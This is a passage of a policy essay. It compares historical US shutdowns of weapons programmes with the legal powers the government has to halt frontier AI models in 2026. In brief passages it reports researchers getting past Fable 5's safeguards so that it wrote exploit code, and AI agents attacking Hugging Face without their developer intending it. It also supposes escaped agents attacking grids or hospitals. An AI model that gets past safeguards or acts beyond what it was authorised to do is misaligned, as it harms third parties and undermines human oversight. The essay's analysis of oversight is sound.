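The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made one civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, responsible for both producing nuclear weapons and keeping that production safe. The Department of Energy (DOE) took over the weapons plants in 1977 and inherited both jobs. By then, commercial power reactors had a separate regulator, but the weapons plants did not. Private contractors ran the plants, and secrecy kept outsiders from learning much about the risks.

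Warnings had little effect under this system. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009), a history the Library of Congress prepared for the board that now oversees the plants, gives several examples. In the late 1950s, an advisory committee called a containment dome "essential" for a planned reactor at Hanford, Washington, but the commission built the reactor without one. A 1966 report calling for major safety reforms stayed secret for 21 years. Between 1979 and 1987, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) wrote 21 reports on the weapons complex and consistently asked for more independent oversight.

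A court was the first to impose a real limit on the Department of Energy's (DOE) control of its weapons plants. In 1983 DOE admitted that Y-12, a weapons components plant in Tennessee, had released about two million pounds of mercury since 1950. Two environmental groups sued. DOE argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its plants from the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on hazardous waste, and that complying would mean disclosing secrets. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed, and Justice Department lawyers were still analyzing the dispute in February 1984.

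The federal court ruled against DOE on April 13. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Legal Envtl. Assistance Found. v. Hodel* (1984), it held that the waste law applies to atomic energy plants wherever that is consistent with the Atomic Energy Act, and that Y-12 had discharged pollutants without the required permits. The ruling did not stop production anywhere, but it meant that DOE no longer had sole authority over its plants.

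### N Reactor after Chernobyl

N Reactor, the Hanford reactor without a dome, made plutonium for weapons and also supplied 850 megawatts of electricity. When a Soviet reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, N Reactor was 23 years old and past its design life, and it too had a core of flammable graphite. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that GAO investigators thought its design clearly safer than Chernobyl's but estimated that refurbishing it would cost $1.2 billion. Physics Today (1987) pointed out that N Reactor had no system to control hydrogen around the graphite during an accident.

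Energy Secretary John Herrington asked six outside consultants for advice. They made 88 recommendations but disagreed over whether to keep the reactor running, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Shut Down, Modify Chernobyl-Like Reactor* reported. Two wanted to close it immediately and permanently unless national security required its plutonium, while the other four would have let it run another five years with modifications. On December 12, DOE announced a six-month shutdown for $50 million of safety work. It had closed Hanford's two plutonium-processing plants in October after security lapses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl-Like Reactor in U.S. to Shut Down*.

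N Reactor stopped in January 1987 and never made plutonium again. The $70 million repairs were almost finished by February 1988, but DOE wanted to mothball the reactor to save money. The Los Angeles Times' *$70-Million Overhaul of Nuclear Reactor Nearly Done* put the savings at $150 million in the next year's budget and the number of jobs affected at 3,300. Energy Secretary John Herrington said, "We are awash in plutonium." The government could do without more of it because plutonium has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so the existing stock would outlast any warhead.

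### The Savannah River reactors

Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, increases the explosive power of a warhead and decays quickly. The country's only source of it was three working reactors, K, L and P, at the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina, which the chemical company Du Pont operated for DOE.

Du Pont restarted P Reactor on August 7, 1988, after it had been off for four months for work on its earthquake bracing. The operators pulled neutron-absorbing rods out of the core until a chain reaction could sustain itself. An engineer had badly miscalculated how far the rods would have to come out. The discrepancy was about one and a half times as large as any previous one at Savannah River, but the staff continued without finding the cause. Peach (1988), in *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River*, testimony to Congress for GAO, said that a commercial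 reactor with an unexplained discrepancy of that size would have had to shut down. As xenon, which also absorbs neutrons, built up in the core, the operators could no longer hold the power steady, and they shut the reactor down at about 5 a.m. on August 9.

Part of the tritium in the core had turned into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons, during the four idle months. Nobody had thought to account for it. DOE accepted Du Pont's explanation and allowed another restart the same day, although its local safety office lacked the expertise to check the analysis. Safety staff reporting to DOE headquarters recommended a shutdown on August 15. Two days later the local office sent Du Pont a stern letter, and Du Pont proposed stopping P Reactor, which shut down that evening. The chairman of DOE's outside advisory committee first heard about the trouble from a newspaper reporter.

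Peach concluded that the workers and the public had not been in danger, but asked whether DOE or its contractors were really in control. By October DOE had decided to keep all three reactors shut for safety modifications and better training. The shutdown stopped the entire supply of a material DOE considered indispensable, at a time when the United States had about 22,000 nuclear weapons.

### How long the warheads could wait

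DOE could do this because it had time, and physicists could calculate how much. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so the fraction left after *t* years is 2 to the power of −*t*/12.3. A stock loses about 5.5 percent in one year and about a quarter in five. In October 1988, officials and independent analysts told the Los Angeles Times that existing supplies would probably last at least 18 months without harm to the arsenal (*Tritium Supply Called Enough for Defense Needs*). About 8 percent of a stock decays in that time.

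Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so with no new production, a stock *S* covers a constant need *R* for 12.3 × log₂(*S*/*R*) years. A surplus of 10 percent lasts about 20 months, and a surplus of a third lasts about five years. Reducing the need extends this time as effectively as adding to the stock. By 1993 the United States planned to cut its 1988 arsenal by about three-quarters. A stock that only just met the need in 1988 would cover a quarter of that need for two half-lives, or until about 2012. GAO's *Nuclear Arsenal Reductions Allow Consideration of Tritium Production Options* (1993) gives DOE's projection, also 2012. The close match is partly luck, because the real quantities are secret and DOE's projection counted a reserve.

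Officials had expected to run short of tritium much sooner. Herrington argued in 1988 that the nuclear deterrent needed "a steady, reliable supply" of it, and Physics Today reported that DOE wanted two new reactors "on an urgent schedule" for $6.8 billion. DOE could not have foreseen how many weapons would soon be retired. But in 1991 Rezendes told Congress, in *GAO's Views on Decreasing Tritium Requirements and Their Effect on DOE Programs*, that DOE's own data now showed enough tritium for several years even if no reactor restarted. He suggested using the time to address the safety problems first.

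DOE continued with K Reactor, spending about $1.7 billion on improvements. It ran the reactor briefly in 1992 and gave up on it in April 1993. In December 1998 the energy secretary chose to have commercial power reactors make the tritium instead, a decision recorded in the Department of Energy's *Tritium Supply and Recycling Record of Decision*. They have done so since 2003, according to Lynceans' *US tritium production for the nuclear weapons stockpile* (2020).

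For an AI model, the equivalent reserve is how long a unit could keep doing its essential work with the model switched off. Suppose a headquarters needs 40 supply plans a day, its staff can write 30 by hand, and it has 140 finished plans in stock. The stock would cover the shortfall of 10 plans a day for 14 days. An older model already running on the same network would extend that time, as would having more people who remember how to write the plans.

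This kind of reserve also shrinks over time, as experienced staff leave and contractors write new software that the older model can't run. Nobody knows how fast this happens, but the rate will differ between offices and may rise as people get used to the model. An agency could measure its reserve by switching the model off for a day and later for a week.

Users should not be the only ones who make the measurement. DOE had an incentive to make its need for tritium sound urgent while it was asking for new reactors, and auditors from outside the department had to point out that the need was no longer urgent.

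### The raid on Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, near Denver, had made the plutonium cores of American warheads since 1952. On June 6, 1989, about 70 FBI agents and EPA staff arrived with a warrant to search for evidence of environmental crimes. Plainclothes agents had got in first by pretending they wanted to discuss an eco-terrorist threat, according to NTI's *When the FBI Raided a U.S. Nuclear Facility*. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Then* (2014) notes that it was the first time two federal agencies had raided a third. Investigators took 135 boxes of records from the plant and 49 from DOE offices in New Mexico, according to Exchange Monitor's *Groups Want Information on Closure of Rocky Flats Weapons Plant*.

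The warrant allowed the agents to collect evidence but not to stop production. DOE did not halt plutonium work until November, five months later, according to *Rocky Flats Nuclear Facility*, an encyclopedia entry. The following April, DOE disclosed that about 62 pounds of plutonium had collected in the plant's ventilation ducts. Too much plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction. A DOE official said 400 grams was safe under the most cautious assumptions, and the ducts held about 70 times that amount in total.

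DOE still planned to reopen Rocky Flats one building at a time. In August 1991 a federal court found that DOE had stored radioactive waste there without a permit, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1991). The contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992. That year the government also canceled the W-88 warhead, which removed the remaining reason to make plutonium parts at the plant, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Rocky Flats, Colorado*.

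The United States lost its only factory for producing warhead cores in quantity, and in 2026 DOE was still building up production at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The abrupt stop also created dangers. It left large quantities of plutonium and other hazardous substances where they were, and keeping them safe took a sizable workforce for years, according to *Beyond the Buildings*, a DOE timeline of the site (Buffer, 2003). Halting an AI agent mid-task could create similar but milder dangers if it left behind half-changed files or passwords that still worked.

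### A safety board with no power to stop production

Congress had been debating since 1987 whether to put an outsider in charge of safety at the plants. One House bill would have created an administrator who could suspend operations that endangered the public. Defense officials and their allies in the Senate objected that a regulator might insist on minor repairs while the tritium ran out, which they called "unilaterally disarming". Senator John Glenn, whose bill became the basis of the law, assured them that his safety board could not shut anything down.

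President Reagan signed the law creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board on September 29, 1988. The president appoints nuclear safety experts to the board's five seats for fixed terms. The board can inspect plants, demand documents and publish recommendations. The energy secretary must answer the recommendations but may reject them. If the board finds a severe or imminent danger, it also informs the president.

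The board began work in October 1989, so it had nothing to do with the reactor shutdowns, but it had more influence when DOE wanted to restart facilities. It agreed to let K Reactor run at 30 percent of its historical full power, but found that the evidence did not support going much higher. In December 1991, Congress barred any plutonium building at Rocky Flats from reopening until the board determined that the public was adequately protected. Legislators would not let an outsider interrupt production but were willing to let one delay a restart, presumably because the military was already managing without the plant.

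Offenhauer credits the board with considerable influence and reports that energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation in its first 20 years. The board commissioned that history, so its praise should be discounted somewhat, but the record of acceptances is a fact. The board is much weaker in 2026. By August it had one member left, too few to issue formal recommendations, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), published by the activist site nuclear-news. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reports that the board's chair complained to Congress over the summer that the board could not get unredacted reports, operational databases or schedules of highly hazardous work. Presidents and energy secretaries can disable an overseer of this kind without changing the law, by leaving seats empty and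 withholding documents.

### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the military to dispose of its stocks, and limited further research to defense. In February 1970, he extended the order to toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Nixon could do this on his own authority. His defense secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a policy review in the spring of 1969, after a nerve gas test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep and turned public opinion against chemical and biological weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using biological weapons, but Nixon's other advisers thought them too unpredictable to be of much use to a country with a nuclear arsenal.

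The decision took about six months, and destroying the stocks took about three years. But in 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency still had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which its scientists had stored in a laboratory instead of destroying.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its secret program. Anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western governments learned the true size of the program only from defectors around the end of the Cold War. Nixon's decision held because it did not depend on what the Soviet Union did. The United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons.

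### The nuclear test moratorium

The pause in nuclear testing did depend on the other side. In August 1958, as public alarm about radioactive fallout grew, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a test ban were to open in Geneva. The United States carried out 37 tests in the final weeks before that deadline. Britain and the Soviet Union also stopped that fall, the Soviet Union after two last tests in early November.

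No treaty bound the three governments, and no inspectors checked on them. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first, and the country continued to hold off. The pause reduced safety somewhat, because weapons designers could no longer use full tests to find out whether a warhead might explode in an accident. Eisenhower allowed them to run small secret experiments that released almost no nuclear energy.

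The Soviet government announced on August 30, 1961, that it would resume testing, and did so two days later. It set off more than 50 devices in a little over two months, including the most powerful bomb ever exploded, so its preparations must have been well under way during the talks. The United States resumed underground tests on September 15 and atmospheric tests the following April. The halt, which each side observed only as long as the other did, had lasted less than three years. The 1963 treaty was more limited and lasted longer. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but still allowed underground tests.

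### Grounding the V-22

Armed forces also routinely halt the use of equipment already in service. On November 29, 2023, an Air Force V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, crashed off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing all eight people on board. The next day, Japan asked the United States to suspend Osprey flights. The American services kept flying Ospreys until December 6, when they grounded the whole fleet of about 400 after early findings pointed to a failed part rather than crew error.

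Engineers at Naval Air Systems Command, which manages the aircraft for all three services that fly it, decide whether it is fit to fly, and the units that need it for missions have to accept their judgment. No court or outside regulator was involved in the grounding. The Navy went back to older C-2 cargo planes to supply its carriers, and other units used helicopters or did without.

The command let the Osprey fly again on March 8, 2024, after about three months, with extra inspections and a rule to stay within reach of an airfield. Its engineers knew which part had failed but had not fully established why, and the command was evidently not prepared to wait much longer for a complete answer. The services paused flights again that December, after another Osprey had similar trouble.

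### What made the stops possible

Outsiders helped mostly by uncovering problems. A newspaper reporter, a court in Tennessee, GAO and the FBI brought out facts that DOE had missed or kept to itself, and DOE then usually halted the operations. It ordered or agreed to the shutdowns of N Reactor and the Savannah River reactors. The Osprey case shows that an overseer can be part of the military, provided it doesn't answer to the people flying the missions. For AI models on classified networks, this would mean giving someone outside the command that uses a model full access to the records of how it behaves.

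After every stop, governments also still had something to fall back on: a stock of plutonium or tritium, a nuclear deterrent, or an older cargo plane. Most of the orders were narrow. DOE could turn off P Reactor without deciding whether the country should have nuclear weapons. Likewise, an order to stop using one version of a model for one kind of work would be easier to give than an order to stop using AI, and the units affected would have less reason to resist it.

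Most of these stops arguably came very late. DOE and its predecessors ignored warnings for 30 years and acted when the weapons were losing their importance. The history of L Reactor supports this view, since safety had little to do with the decisions to stop and restart it. The government put the reactor on standby in 1968 because it needed less material. In 1980 it decided to bring the reactor back because it needed more (Department of Energy, 1984).

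The easing of the Cold War helps explain why the reactors stayed off, but it is a weaker explanation for why they were shut down. P Reactor shut down in August 1988, more than a year before the Berlin Wall fell, when DOE considered new tritium urgent. Nixon, too, gave up biological weapons during the Vietnam War. The thaw gave DOE more time. Without the arms cuts, the tritium reserve would have run low within a few years, and DOE would probably have restarted the reactors with some of their safety problems unsolved. It was planning to do so in 1991, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Supplies of Tritium Gas Held Adequate* reported. So a reserve makes a halt possible for a while, but a government that still wants the product when the reserve runs out will be under great pressure to start again.

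### Where software differs

The nuclear plant closures are good evidence that governments can stop making a dangerous thing, but much weaker evidence that they can stop using one. After P Reactor shut down, every existing American warhead still worked as well as before. The closest equivalent in AI to closing a weapons plant is a pause in training. Switching off a model that a headquarters is using takes away a capability immediately, as grounding the Osprey did. That grounding lasted three months, and the terms for ending it included exceptions.

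Reactors also stay in one place, and officials at Savannah River knew how many they had. The shellfish toxin is a better comparison for model weights, because a few people kept it in a small space against a president's order, and nobody outside their agency noticed for five years.

In 1988, xenon buildup reduced P Reactor's power even while the staff misunderstood what was happening, and DOE then had more than a week to decide what to do. Nothing comparable slows an AI agent that has broken into other computers, and the agent can do its damage well before officials meet a second time.

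Software is much easier to stop in one respect, because a mistaken shutdown is easy to reverse. GAO reported in 1993 that bringing K Reactor back from standby would take about four years and $1.3 billion. A model can be running again within hours if somebody has kept the weights and the machines. An official who is unsure whether an alarm is real can therefore switch a model off while investigating, as long as the people using it can manage without it for that long.

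## What existing US law lets the government stop

No US law gives officials a general power to shut down an AI model. Instead, they have older powers that Congress wrote to deal with smugglers, sanctions, telephone lines and power plants. In summer 2026 the Commerce Department used one of these powers to take a frontier model off the market, and another lab held back a release because two White House offices asked it to.

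### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

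The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and the company refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw.

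On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreigner could use either model. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. The department had fairly regularly sent such "is informed" letters to stop chip sales to specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

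The department could move this fast because it needed little outside approval. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications (S&P Global, 2026). The Pentagon therefore had no formal veto over the withdrawal. Kessler also denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter, and said the department had made its own assessment of the risk.

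The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Four days later, Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless requests more often.

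Anthropic tested the same tasks on its older models and some competitors' models. Every model it tried could write the exploit, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government has published nothing to rebut the finding. If the finding is right, the department withdrew one product over a capability that many products still on sale also have. This power is attractive in an emergency because the department can act quickly, but that speed also meant that nobody outside the department had to check the facts first.

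### A request to OpenAI

Within two weeks of Lutnick's letter, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American lab to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and released the model to about 20 companies on June 26, but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

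The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested GPT-5.6, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said companies alone decide when to release their models.

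OpenAI could presumably have refused, since no official publicly cited a law authorizing the request. But it had just seen the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's best product in one evening. The request worked about as well as an order and would have been harder for a court to review.

GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9. According to Fortune, agents running GPT-5.6 and an unreleased OpenAI prototype began their attack on Hugging Face the same day. The government had spent two weeks on what customers would get, but it had no comparable arrangement for OpenAI's internal use of its models.

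### Executive Order 14409, the framework and the Accord

President Trump had signed an order on early access to new models on June 2, ten days before Lutnick's letter. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. A lab may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare.

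The order binds federal agencies, which had 60 days to set up the test and a "voluntary framework", but it does not bind the labs or let anyone halt a model. Trump included a clause stating that the section on access does not authorize mandatory licensing, though the clause does not prohibit it either. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law, so Lutnick could send his letter without contradicting the president.

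In early August, officials finished the framework for evaluating AI models and showed it to invited companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House decided not to publish it. Public information about it comes from people who were briefed. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from August 4, describes it as covering closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. It leaves out open-weight models. A third Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reported that companies had sent comments on a draft, but those at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the final text. It also reported that the framework has no procedure for reporting incidents publicly.

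On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The companies voluntarily promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

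The Accord got its first deadlines on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that board reviews also have a January deadline. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that companies face no penalty for missing the dates. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force in charge.

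An auditor might discover a danger that officials would otherwise miss, but the Accord gives neither the auditor nor Clayton the power to order a company to stop anything. An official who wanted to act on the auditor's findings would have to use some other power.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, argues that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. He points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether a lab that joins may still share models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reasons that the framework was "voluntary" in name only after the June export controls, because labs had seen what could happen to a model the government disliked.

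Critics with very different politics agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted in early June that the order would turn into involuntary preapproval, and considered the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 proof that it had. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was building something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor had built.

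Kessler came close to confirming this when a congressman asked him how the government could make the next lab come forward if the process was voluntary. He said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models from labs that did not follow the path in the June order.

The White House replies that labs decide for themselves when to release models. That is legally correct. Just Security explains that the order had to be voluntary because the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without a statute. But the White House's reply is less convincing as a description of what OpenAI experienced.

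The system is not quite licensing, because a license also protects the company that holds it, and a lab that cooperates here gets no assurance that it can keep its product on the market. Anthropic worked with the government for weeks on testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and received Lutnick's letter three days after the launch. The system also hardly applies to models that labs use only internally or have already released as open weights, so even a strict version would leave officials unable to stop many of the models they might worry about.

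### Emergency powers written for other purposes

Several other laws give officials power over companies, money, communications or electricity. None was written for AI.

| Power | Who holds it | How fast it works | What it can stop | Use on AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | President, mostly through departments such as Commerce | Days | Possibly the use of materials or facilities, through an allocation order | Reporting duties for labs in 2023; a threat against Anthropic in 2026 |
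| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | President, usually through the Treasury or Commerce | Same day, after declaring an emergency | Dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | Limits on American investment in Chinese AI |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act | President | Same day, after a proclamation | Communications | None known |
| Federal Power Act emergency orders | Energy secretary | Same day | Very little; they mostly require supply | None known against a model |
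| Supply-chain exclusion laws | Defense secretary and other agency heads | Weeks, or less if urgent | Use by agencies and their contractors | Anthropic in 2026 |
| Emergency cybersecurity directives | Homeland Security; the NSA director for national security systems | Hours | Agencies' own use | None known |
| Court injunctions | A federal judge, usually at the request of the government | Hours to weeks | Whatever the judge orders the parties to stop | Deletion of AI models in settlements |

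The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Under Commerce Department regulations, an allocation order can require a company to stop making an item or using a facility. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to keep scarce masks and gloves from leaving the country. The act is best known for making companies produce things, because it also lets the president put the government's orders ahead of other customers'. Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude.

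An official could try to use an allocation order to take data centers away from a training run, but the order would have to promote the national defense. To control the ordinary civilian market, the president must also find that a material is scarce and that the government can't meet its defense needs in any other way. Computing power might pass that test, but a dangerous model would not, because the problem is too many copies rather than a shortage.

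IEEPA, the 1977 law behind most American sanctions, is better suited to a prohibition. Once the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, he can block transactions involving property in which foreigners have an interest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services, which makes IEEPA broader than export law in this respect. The article still considers IEEPA an even weaker basis for the June order.

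Congress exempted "informational materials" from IEEPA. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban the video app TikTok, and a lab could argue that a model's answers are information too. IEEPA also requires a foreign threat. A stolen copy of a model running in another country would meet that requirement, but an American lab's agent that escaped in an American data center might not.

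Section 706 lets a president who proclaims a war or threat of war close "any facility or station for wire communication". Any national emergency is enough to close a radio station. Franklin Roosevelt used the section in December 1941 to give a defense board control over radio stations, and Congress extended it to wires a few weeks later. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers the internet. If it does, a president could disconnect a data center, which would stop an agent there from attacking anyone outside but leave the model running. The president would first have to proclaim a war or threat of war, which few presidents would want to do over a software fault at an American company.

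Emergency orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act let the energy secretary require power companies to generate and deliver electricity, which is the opposite of what a shutdown would need. Since May 2025 he has used them repeatedly to keep old coal plants open. Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, is somewhat more promising. If the president declares a "grid security emergency", the secretary can order whatever measures are needed to protect the grid. He could perhaps have a utility disconnect a data center from which an AI agent was attacking power stations, but not if the agent was attacking hospitals instead.

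### The government's own computers

Officials have much more power over the AI systems that agencies run themselves. The supply-chain laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic let it exclude a supplier, but they are procurement laws, and the Pentagon was still removing Claude six months after using them.

Cybersecurity law lets the government act faster. On December 13, 2020, after Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to the network software SolarWinds Orion, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the software immediately and report by noon the next day that they had done so. The department could presumably issue a similar directive about an AI model that was breaking into agencies' files. Executive Order 14409 uses a slower version of this power to improve agencies' defenses.

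Homeland Security's power does not cover national security systems, which include the classified networks. President Joe Biden gave the NSA director a similar power over those systems in a January 2022 memorandum. This may be the closest that existing rules come to an emergency shutdown power over military copies of a frontier model, because the director can order another agency to act on a threat without first going through procurement. The power is limited to threats to information security, so it would clearly apply to an agent that stole passwords on a classified network, but probably not to a model that gave commanders subtly bad advice.

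The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos this spring. The official who decides which models need closer review, and who might have to order one removed from classified networks, therefore runs an agency that has its own reasons to keep them in use.

### Court orders

A judge can order a company to stop almost anything that breaks the law. If waiting would cause irreparable harm, the judge can issue the order within hours, without hearing from the company. An order issued this way normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it.

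The most useful precedent for an escaped agent is probably the Coreflood case of April 2011. Criminals had used a program called Coreflood to take control of a very large number of private computers. A federal court in Connecticut let the government replace the criminals' command servers with its own, which then sent a stop command to the program on each infected machine in the United States. The government did not need to visit those computers or ask each owner first. This worked because Coreflood regularly contacted a server for instructions, which an AI agent that made its own decisions might not do.

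A court also needs a violation of law to act. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking law requires intentional access, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face. A prosecutor would have to argue that the company was responsible for what its agents did on their own. Consumer protection law does not depend on intent in the same way. The Federal Trade Commission has used it to make companies delete AI models, beginning in 2021 with the photo app Everalbum, which had trained facial recognition on users' pictures. That case took much longer than an emergency would allow.

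### The steel mills and emergency action without a statute

If no statute applies, a president might order a lab to shut down without one. The Supreme Court rejected a comparable order by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman had told his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. Truman relied on his general constitutional powers. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's authority has to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that being commander in chief did not entitle Truman to seize private factories at home.

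Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought presidents have the most power when Congress has authorized an action and the least when they go against its wishes, with an uncertain "zone of twilight" between. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants during labor disputes in 1947 and decided against it.

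A shutdown order without a statute would probably fall into the twilight zone, since Congress has neither granted nor refused such a power. A lab's lawyers would try to show that Congress has refused it. They could point out that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such use. This argument has the same form as the one based on what Congress did in 1947, but one chamber's vote is weaker evidence.

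*Youngstown* is less of an obstacle in a real emergency than it first appears, for two reasons. First, Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, believed that a president may act without a statute in a grave enough crisis if Congress has not laid down a procedure for it. An AI agent disabling hospitals would be a stronger case for such action than a strike. Second, the steel companies waited three weeks for their first injunction, and the Supreme Court ruled 55 days after the seizure. A two-day shutdown would be over before most courts could rule. If the company refused to obey, though, the president would need either a judge's help or soldiers at the data center.

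The decision does not protect a model on the government's own machines, because there the president is giving orders to his subordinates. Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had no power to tell agencies to stop using Claude.

### How defense ties change these powers

A lab that sells to the Pentagon has more to lose by refusing a government request. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the framework as saying that it depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The White House asked OpenAI, which had a classified contract, to delay GPT-5.6, while Anthropic, which had already lost most of its standing at the Pentagon, received a legal order. Two cases are weak evidence, and Anthropic had reportedly refused a request before it received the order. But the cases are consistent with the idea that contracts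 let officials persuade labs to do what they would otherwise have to compel.

The labs' defense and intelligence work also gives the government information about their models. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had fought with Anthropic, said in June that the labs had all agreed to let the government examine risky models for 30 days, and gave "even Anthropic" credit for it. Officials could also learn from the NSA's classified tests about a danger that no civilian agency has the skill to find.

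Secrecy makes that knowledge harder to use. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller labs not invited to the August meeting do not know whether the rules cover them. As a result, they may never submit a model. If a company challenged a halt in court, the government might refuse to disclose the classified test it relied on. Judges often defer to such claims, as the D.C. Circuit did over Claude. That deference would also help an official who ordered a halt for a bad reason.

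The government's legal powers to stop a model are narrowest when the military itself is using it. Export controls restrict what foreigners receive, so Lutnick's letter would not have stopped American officers in Virginia from using a model. The Defense Production Act lets the Pentagon demand that a lab keep supplying one. An agency that wanted to switch off a military copy would have to rely on the NSA director, the defense secretary or the president, and all three would hear from the commanders who needed it.

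### What a court could settle

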